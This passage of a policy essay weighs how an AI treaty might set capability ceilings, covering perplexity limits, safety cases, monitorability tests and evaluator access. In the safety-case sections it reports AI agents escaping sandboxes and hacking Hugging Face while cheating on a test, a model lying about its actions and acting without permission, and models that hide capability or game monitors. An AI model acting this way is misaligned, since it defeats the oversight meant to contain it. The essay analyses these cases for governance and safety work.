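- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. He thinks it matters because lower scores tend to bring new abilities.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
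- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and as models approach the floor, small gains will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence.

The unknown floor would make it hard to choose a series of limits. If a treaty set ceilings at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, the last of these equal steps might permit a much larger increase in ability than the first. If the floor is above 0.60, the last ceiling would never apply.

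### Limits relative to people

Eight days later OpenAI published a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that included Pachocki's idea in a broader set of principles. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" because they think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also want developers to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before they pass each capability threshold. The first test would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

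Altman and Brockman give two reasons for raising the limits. The first is growing confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques, which is the usual reason in the treaty drafts. The second is growth in human capabilities. If education or better tools made people more capable, a limit defined by its distance from human ability could rise without any progress in AI safety.

Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", to be used alongside other evaluations. Unlike an IQ score, however, a model's perplexity on a sample of company code involves no comparison with people. They do not explain how to convert a score such as 0.70 into a distance from human ability, so a treaty that adopted their principle would need another test to apply it.

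The statement is also vague about enforcement. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman do say that without shared standards, more cautious developers are at a competitive disadvantage.

### A perplexity limit tested on OpenAI's own models

Suppose governments had set a perplexity limit of 0.90 in 2023, just below GPT-4's 0.91. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The limit would therefore have missed most of that progress. It might have caught only GPT-4.5, a larger model that Mowshowitz names as the exception.

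Pachocki could reply that reasoning drew out an ability that GPT-4 already had. On this view, the important threshold was the one OpenAI crossed with GPT-4, and reviewers should have examined that model for everything later training might bring out of it. They could not have done so in 2023 because the techniques did not exist yet. Once they had approved a model at 0.91, a rule based on perplexity alone would not have prompted them to review its successors.

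A perplexity ceiling would matter more now, because pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz calls the fall in perplexity from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and OpenAI's next internal model scores even better. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. So how useful a perplexity ceiling is depends on where progress comes from at the time, which governments could not know when they signed the treaty.

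The graph may be unreliable. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that its shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the scores. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of test data is small. The sample is also all code, and Pachocki concedes that performance on code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

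The scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for the change. Suppose a model's logarithms for a passage add up to 900. If the old tokenizer split the passage into 1,000 tokens, the model scores 0.90. If the new one splits it into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well scores 1.00 and looks worse. An uncorrected switch could have hidden some progress after GPT-4 and made that part of the graph look flatter than it should. Researchers can avoid the problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

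### Comparing scores between companies

A treaty would have to apply the same limit to every developer, but their scores are not currently comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no log-perplexity figures from other companies are available. Pachocki has conceded that scores from different labs are not directly comparable, and Microsoft's AI chief said much the same in PYMNTS. Researchers at Google DeepMind also say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

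OpenAI could not simply share its test data, because the data is its own code and a rival could train on it. An inspectorate would need its own secret test set, with many kinds of text and an agreed way of counting.

Even then, a company close to the limit would benefit from a worse score, although developers normally want a good one. Such a company could, for instance, leave most of its programming data out of pretraining and add it in post-training, after the inspectors had measured the model. OpenAI's published scores date from a time when it had no reason to do this.

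Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful despite these problems. He suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same company, where the trend matters more than the exact figure. Such comparisons are enough for outsiders to notice when progress speeds up, but not for a treaty that would block one company's model and allow another's. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track, and to set limits around, in many possible schemes for slowing AI progress. Tenobrus was unsure that it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because it also captures improvements in efficiency.

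### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

Dario Amodei prefers thresholds that a government agency sets and enforces. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability.

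The fifth principle is the closest to a default ceiling. According to UA.News, Amodei considers slowing capabilities down by law, either by limiting the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable or by prohibiting models that have reached a certain level of capability without appropriate safety measures. He favours the second. Hot Air's summary adds that an agency would set the capability thresholds and the matching safety and security requirements, and that Amodei names the AI safety body at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for this role. The agency could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger.

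*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the blocking power to cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. Decisions would have to follow "a well-defined administrative process". His proposal, unlike OpenAI's, has an enforcer, but it leaves the thresholds to the agency. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei credits OpenAI for its perplexity measure. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete metric of its own, though it says it prefers tests of capability.

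The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors without human involvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which the agency could increase substantially, and narrow exceptions for safety and security work. He compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the rule to itself.

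Like a pause with an end date, a waiting period runs out even if nobody has shown that the model is safe. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day wait would allow six. The company could also continue its research with the previous model during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He is right about the waiting period, but the fifth principle could stop such an acceleration if the agency chose strict thresholds, which do not exist yet.

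Other critics doubt that Anthropic will support the law its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's fifth principle would remove that restriction.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support the option that Amodei rejected. Companies would publish how they divide their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The cap would cover experiments in post-training and reasoning, which a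 limit on any single training run can miss, but it would not set a level at which development stops. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI research on AI. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The main alternative to a single number is to define thresholds by what a model can do. Evaluators might test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks or escape its developers' control. AI companies already define their own thresholds this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy in METR's original 2024 review used capability thresholds.

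Tests like these can catch gains from post-training and reasoning, because evaluators examine the finished model. They also make a ceiling easier to justify, because governments can explain why they would forbid a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, but would find it hard to explain why 0.69 is forbidden and 0.71 is not. Companies' results are comparable if the evaluators use the same tests under the same conditions.

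The disadvantage of a capability ceiling is that evaluators cannot test a model until it has been built, and developers often don't know beforehand what it will be able to do. By then it can be stolen, and the company's own staff may be using it. A government that wanted to stop the training run would have had to predict the result. Anthropic (2026) faced a version of this problem in its June policy framework, which covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks but adds revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Officials can check a company's spending before anyone knows what its next model will be able to do.

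Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a related objection to schemes that block models one at a time. He compares them to a driver who plans to brake only near the edge of a cliff, and whose brakes may work less well than expected. He adds that thieves could take a company's algorithmic discoveries and use them harmfully even if the company never built a dangerous model. Amodei's version partly answers the first objection, because the agency could also block training. But the agency would still rely on tests of earlier models, and OpenAI's experience below 0.8 suggests that the next model may have abilities its predecessors lacked.

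Inspectors could test copies of the model at intervals during training, as the MIRI draft allows. These tests would give some warning, but a copy taken halfway through pretraining has had no post-training, so it would probably do worse than the finished model. Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

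Perplexity has an advantage here, because developers can measure it throughout pretraining and stop the run when the score reaches a limit.

| Measure | When inspectors can read it | Gains it can miss | Comparable between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts, from the plan | Better algorithms and longer reasoning | Yes, with agreed rules for counting |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Post-training and reasoning | Not yet |
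| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Mostly after training | Abilities nobody tested for | Yes, under the same test conditions |

The choice of measure also affects how much a company could lose. Under a compute ceiling, a company planning the imaginary training run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP knows whether the run is lawful before it starts. Under a perplexity limit of 0.70, it might have to stop partway through, with weeks of reserved computing time left. Under a ceiling on dangerous capabilities, it may learn that its model is unlawful only after paying for the whole run, and the government then has to make it lock away or delete a working system.

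## What would a system have to show to pass the safety review?

A developer would have to present a safety case, an argument that its system is safe enough, to get a certificate to exceed the ceiling. Aguirre's scheme already requires safety cases at its lower tiers. Safety-critical industries have a history of using such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as releasing it, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The states in a treaty would therefore have to decide how much risk they accept before any system could pass or fail.

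The argument a developer must make depends on what its system can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises to have particular safeguards ready by the time a model reaches a particular capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help from it. A treaty with several tiers would be a series of such promises. States could sign it while disagreeing about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, because they would only have to agree on what to do if those capabilities arrived.

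At a low tier, a developer can argue that its system is incapable of serious harm. If the system could cause serious harm, the developer must argue that safeguards would prevent it. A very capable system might get around the safeguards, so at the top tier the developer must argue that the system would not try, or that people would notice if it did. No treaty draft assigns these arguments to tiers in detail, though Aguirre's requirements rise in a similar order.

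### Showing that a system cannot do serious harm

The easiest safety argument to check is that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker. Evaluators give it the tasks an attacker would need help with, and if it fails by a wide margin, its safeguards hardly matter.

OpenAI had to rely on this argument when it released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Before the release, the company trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. It concluded that even this copy did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either field. METR reviewed the method and published a summary that October, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

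Such a result can go out of date, as GPT-4's later gains from reasoning showed, so a certificate at this tier would need a safety margin and a date for repeating the tests. Frontier developers can no longer use the argument for cybersecurity. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

### Showing that safeguards would hold

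After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could no longer assume that its sandboxes (isolated computing environments) would contain its models. It expanded its monitoring and replayed the agents' recorded activity to see whether the new system would have caught them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

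The replay shows that the monitors would catch an attack that OpenAI already knew about when it built them. A live incident in September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But containment had still failed, and 15 minutes might be too long for a faster or more harmful action. OpenAI also reported both results itself.

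A reviewer would also need to know how many false alarms the monitors raise. OpenAI wants monitors that miss very little, and such monitors tend to flag harmless behaviour. If a company's agents produced 100,000 activity records a day and the monitors flagged 1% of the harmless ones, staff would have to check about 1,000 false alarms daily and might start to skim.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) lists what a fuller argument should contain. It covers frontier reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model earns rewards for successful work. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability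 brings unexpected complexity.

Bu Shuqing's summary for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), sets out the procedure in detail. The training team must cover three subjects:

- Alignment training. The team repairs faulty training tasks so that the model does not earn rewards by cheating, and tracks whether it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
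- Containment. The team attacks its own sandboxes to find gaps, and keeps records of what the agents do that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring. Urgent alerts come with a deadline, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

A colleague outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

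The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not apply to using the model, inside or outside the company. It also says OpenAI wants to keep the automated graders that assign rewards from seeing the model's chain-of-thought reasoning. If they could see it, a model might learn to write whatever earned rewards and hide the rest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement if the company carried them out in full, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that listing known risks misses the ones nobody has identified. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. A treaty would also have to give someone outside OpenAI a veto, because everyone who has one now works for the company.

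### Showing that a system can be trusted

A safeguard argument gets weaker as the system gets better at finding gaps. OpenAI uses partly trained copies of its newest models to attack its sandboxes. This helps, but the test is reliable only if the copies try their best. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is about models that might not try their best. Apollo, which tests AI for deception, calls a model a schemer if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and such a model might hide how capable it is.

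Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it continues to develop frontier AI:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Demanding tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company's staff were using it.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Each claim needs different evidence. The first requires the training data and the rules for rewarding the model, the second requires tests, and the third requires complete records of the model's work inside the company. The fourth matters most if one of the others is wrong.

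Models can already fail tests of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the new model was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

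Passing is much harder for a model. A model that behaves well in every test might be trustworthy, or it might behave well only when it suspects it is being watched. A top-tier certificate would have to rule out the second possibility, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Monitorability as an alternative to trust

OpenAI's proposed test for its first capability threshold is monitorability, which is an easier standard. Altman and Brockman chose it because, they write, models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

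OpenAI has not published a pass mark. A hypothetical test shows why one would be hard to set. Evaluators give a model 1,000 tasks, each with a hidden opportunity to cheat. The model cheats 200 times, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 180 of these, or 90%. A newer model cheats only 20 times, and the monitor catches 12, or 60%. The newer model cheats less but is harder to monitor, so it would fail a rule that required the monitor to catch 80% of cheating. The evaluators can't be sure of the 60% either, because with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

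A better monitor could raise the score without any change to the model, which would be a fair way to pass if the developer used the same monitor in practice. A developer could also raise the score by training its model to write reasoning that looks open, but then the test would no longer measure what reviewers care about.

If OpenAI is right that monitoring gets harder as capability grows, a monitorability test would become harder to pass at each new threshold. Developers would then need better monitoring methods before they could build more capable models, which is how a default ceiling is supposed to work. The test offers little reassurance, however, about a model whose reasoning people can read but no longer understand. Altman and Brockman expect that interpreting any shared standard will "require some degree of judgment".

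### How far reviewers can rely on the tests

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models now more often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert.

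Tests also miss failures that take a long time to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks and released to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows whole tasks, then restored limited access. A review based only on the earlier tests would probably have passed the model.

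Even realistic tests can only show that serious failures are rarer than some rate, and that rate depends on the number of tests. If a model has a probability p of doing something seriously harmful on each task, the probability that evaluators see no harm in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true probability is below p, they need (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, up to 100 serious failures daily would still be consistent with the evidence.

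More testing can lower that number, but only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Reviewers would also make some mistakes, and the chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows as they issue more.

Evidence about the safety of a planned training run has to come from smaller models. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Such tests probably provide the best evidence available before a run, but that evidence is weakest when the larger model gains an ability that the smaller ones lacked, as OpenAI warns can happen.

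### What a certificate would cover

A certificate would have to name the system, the use and the conditions, because evidence that a system is safe for one use is only weak evidence that it is safe for another. OpenAI separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and controls in the surrounding software as the model gains wider access.

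A treaty could follow the same stages. A training certificate might require the developer to keep the model off the live internet, as OpenAI now does. A certificate for internal use might require the developer to monitor every session in which the model uses tools. For release, reviewers would want evidence about misuse by strangers. If the developer planned to publish the weights, reviewers could not count safeguards that users can remove.

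A certificate should not automatically cover later versions of a system. OpenAI hopes to train future GPT-6 models from the same base model as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so a certificate for the base model would not settle whether each model trained from it was safe. The certificate would also need to lapse if someone showed that one of the assumptions in its safety argument was false, for instance by finding a way out of the sandbox.

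### What outside evaluators have been able to see

Someone other than the developer has to check the safety case. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a company to game. He claims that Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy California's AI law and another that it actually follows. An outsider who sees only the finished document would struggle to tell whether the company follows it.

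AI companies have recently given some outsiders much more access. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also investigated the Hugging Face incident. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received more complete records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but admitted that fear of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

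In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from evaluators had argued against such commercial ties. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

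*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine its four claims, and in the first stage it can see selected models, relevant training data and monitoring systems. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

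Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The limits on publication may matter as much as the limits on access. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

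These evaluators advise and publish but do not decide whether a model may proceed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of the developer's safety claims, and warns that this work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A treaty could use the same method and give the results legal force.

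### When the reviewer is a rival state

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can bind them by contract. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs in each other's countries, and neither government could choose a more lenient reviewer.

Giving inspectors access would become more difficult at each tier. They can test for dangerous capabilities by sending questions to a model and reading the answers, without holding its weights. To check whether training rewarded deception, they need the training data, the code and the reward rules, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, and they could memorise a good idea they saw there. AI companies already worry that evaluators will take what they learn to competitors. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working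 at two companies at once. Such rules would be hard to enforce against another government's officials once they had gone home.

A good safety case also describes its own weak points. A dissent report that lists gaps in a sandbox would help the developer fix them, but it would also help a hostile intelligence service break in. The developer's government would want to redact the report, and the reviewers would then have to decide how much weight to give a safety case with its most important part removed. A state that has built a good test of whether a system helps people make biological weapons may also want to keep it secret from a rival, but the developer cannot challenge a failing result without seeing the test.

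A rival would want to reproduce the results for itself. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the two sides could agree on the tasks and settings, run them many times on a protected copy of the model, and compare the failure rates. They would also have to confirm that the company keeps using the model they tested. One way is to compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it at later inspections. This would detect a substituted model without revealing the original.

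Records of training and internal use are harder to verify. OpenAI recommends storing them so that nobody can change them, but a rival would also ask whether the company had recorded everything. The gaps that METR found at OpenAI show that records can be incomplete even when the company has invited the investigators. Inspectors might have to install their own recording equipment, and the company would then worry about what else it recorded.

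### Evidence by tier

| Tier | Claim to be shown | Evidence available now | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The system cannot do serious harm, even in an attacker's hands | Tests of dangerous capabilities, including tests on copies trained to be dangerous | Assurance that later techniques will not bring out new abilities |
| Middle | Safeguards would contain the system or catch misbehaviour in time | Attacks on the company's own sandboxes, replays of past incidents, response times in live ones | Performance against unfamiliar attacks, confirmed by outsiders |
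| Top, if the developer relies on trust | The system will not work against its developers | Alignment tests, reviews of training data, records of internal use | Tests that a model cannot recognise, and an agreed way to confirm its goals |
| Top, if the developer relies on monitorability | People would notice and understand misbehaviour in time to stop it | Monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions | A pass mark, comparable tests across companies, and proof that the written reasoning is complete |

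## How would the ceilings be revised, and who would decide?

As developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, states would have to lower a ceiling written in FLOP to keep prohibiting models of the same capability. Better ways of checking safety are a reason to raise it. Drafters need a procedure that can both lower and raise the ceiling, sometimes in the same year, and a rule for what happens when the states cannot agree.

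### How far a ceiling would have to fall

If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of r every year, a ceiling of C FLOP must fall to C / r^t after t years to keep forbidding models of the same capability. The table applies this to a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows how long sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave outside monitored facilities, would take to reach each ceiling.

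| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Ceiling after one year | Ceiling after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach the three-year ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5 weeks |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1 week |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 50 minutes |

If the states left the ceiling at 10^25 FLOP instead, a developer could lawfully build the model from the imaginary 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP run after about three years at the threefold rate, 22 months at the sixfold rate, or less than ten months at the sixtyfold rate.

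The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. Their 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year, so the sixfold rate is near the fast end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of the halving time, six months (a guess by Dario Amodei) and seven and a half months.

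These estimates mostly leave out post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include it, and its best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The sixtyfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the compute needed fell. The median across capability levels is 16 times a year, and a weighted average gives 60. The MIRI researcher who did the analysis expected about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Nobody has shown that such a rate could last three years, so the bottom row of the table is a calculation and not a forecast.

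The progress that matters most for a ceiling is catching up with known results, because the ceiling has to keep out models that somebody has already shown to be possible. But developers probably catch up partly by distilling larger models, so a treaty that stopped the larger models would leave them less to copy.

### Why the rate is so uncertain

The published estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Each estimate depends on few models, because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy too quickly to compare models over many years. Some estimates also depend on doubtful assumptions. A statistical model built by the essay's author assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. A critic pointed out that this was false and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

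*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures how much capability rises each year at a fixed level of training compute. The results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

A ceiling may also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, because some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from a few old ones that save more compute at larger scale. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

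The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, however, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is a more natural explanation. A ceiling on compute would not stop companies from improving their data.

### What a low ceiling does to ordinary computer users

People who only use AI models would notice nothing at first, because the ceiling applies to training. Problems would start once the ceiling fell far enough for small clusters to reach it. Sixteen H100s would take twenty years to reach a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP but only five weeks to reach one of 4.6 × 10^22, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters under the lower ceiling.

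Scher and colleagues calculate that the cluster size that triggers inspection would shrink at the same rate as the compute requirement. If the limit started at sixteen H100s and the requirement fell threefold a year, the limit would be about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and just over half a chip after three. University laboratories and small companies would come under inspection first. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, is about a twelfth as fast as an H100. A single one would exceed the limit after just under five years, or after a little more than two if the requirement fell tenfold a year.

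Governments would then have to register graphics cards, build restrictions into them, or inspect homes. People who play games or edit films would face rules written for data centres. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if one consumer graphics card can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

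The MIRI draft is therefore meant to slow algorithmic progress, by banning research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. Barnett thinks some restriction on research is probably necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. A ban would move the burden from computer owners to machine learning researchers. It would also have to stop nearly every advance, because a single one can be large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress.

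### Lowering and raising the ceiling at once

Safety reviewers may meanwhile have learned to examine more capable systems. Suppose that after a year the states trust their review methods for models that would have needed ten times the ceiling's compute when it was set, and want to let everyone build them. The new ceiling would be the old one multiplied by ten and divided by that year's algorithmic progress. If algorithms had become three times as efficient, a ceiling of 10^25 would rise to 3.3 × 10^25. With a tenfold gain it would stay the same, and with a sixtyfold gain it would fall to 1.7 × 10^24, even though the states were allowing more capable models.

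To avoid this confusion, a treaty could set its ceilings in effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. A ceiling might be set at what 10^25 FLOP would have achieved with the methods of 2026. A technical body would publish the equivalent in ordinary FLOP every few months, much as statisticians publish an inflation figure. Politicians could then debate the effective ceiling and leave the conversion to the technical body.

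But an error in the conversion grows quickly. If the technicians assume threefold progress a year and the truth is tenfold, the ceiling is 11 times too high after two years and 37 times too high after three. An underestimate like this would also be hard to detect, because developers with better methods would have reason to keep quiet about them. The harm from an overestimate would be easier to see, since companies would complain that the treaty had forbidden models it used to allow.

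A technical body would have better data than the researchers who made today's estimates, because developers would have to show it their code and training data. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body may also test the capabilities of models trained below the ceiling and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. According to the draft's commentary, new ways of prompting an old model can make it perform much better on an important test, so a ceiling can become too high even if no one trains a new model.

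### What could trigger a rise

A treaty could tie a higher ceiling to a scientific milestone, a safe record at the tier below, a vote or a date.

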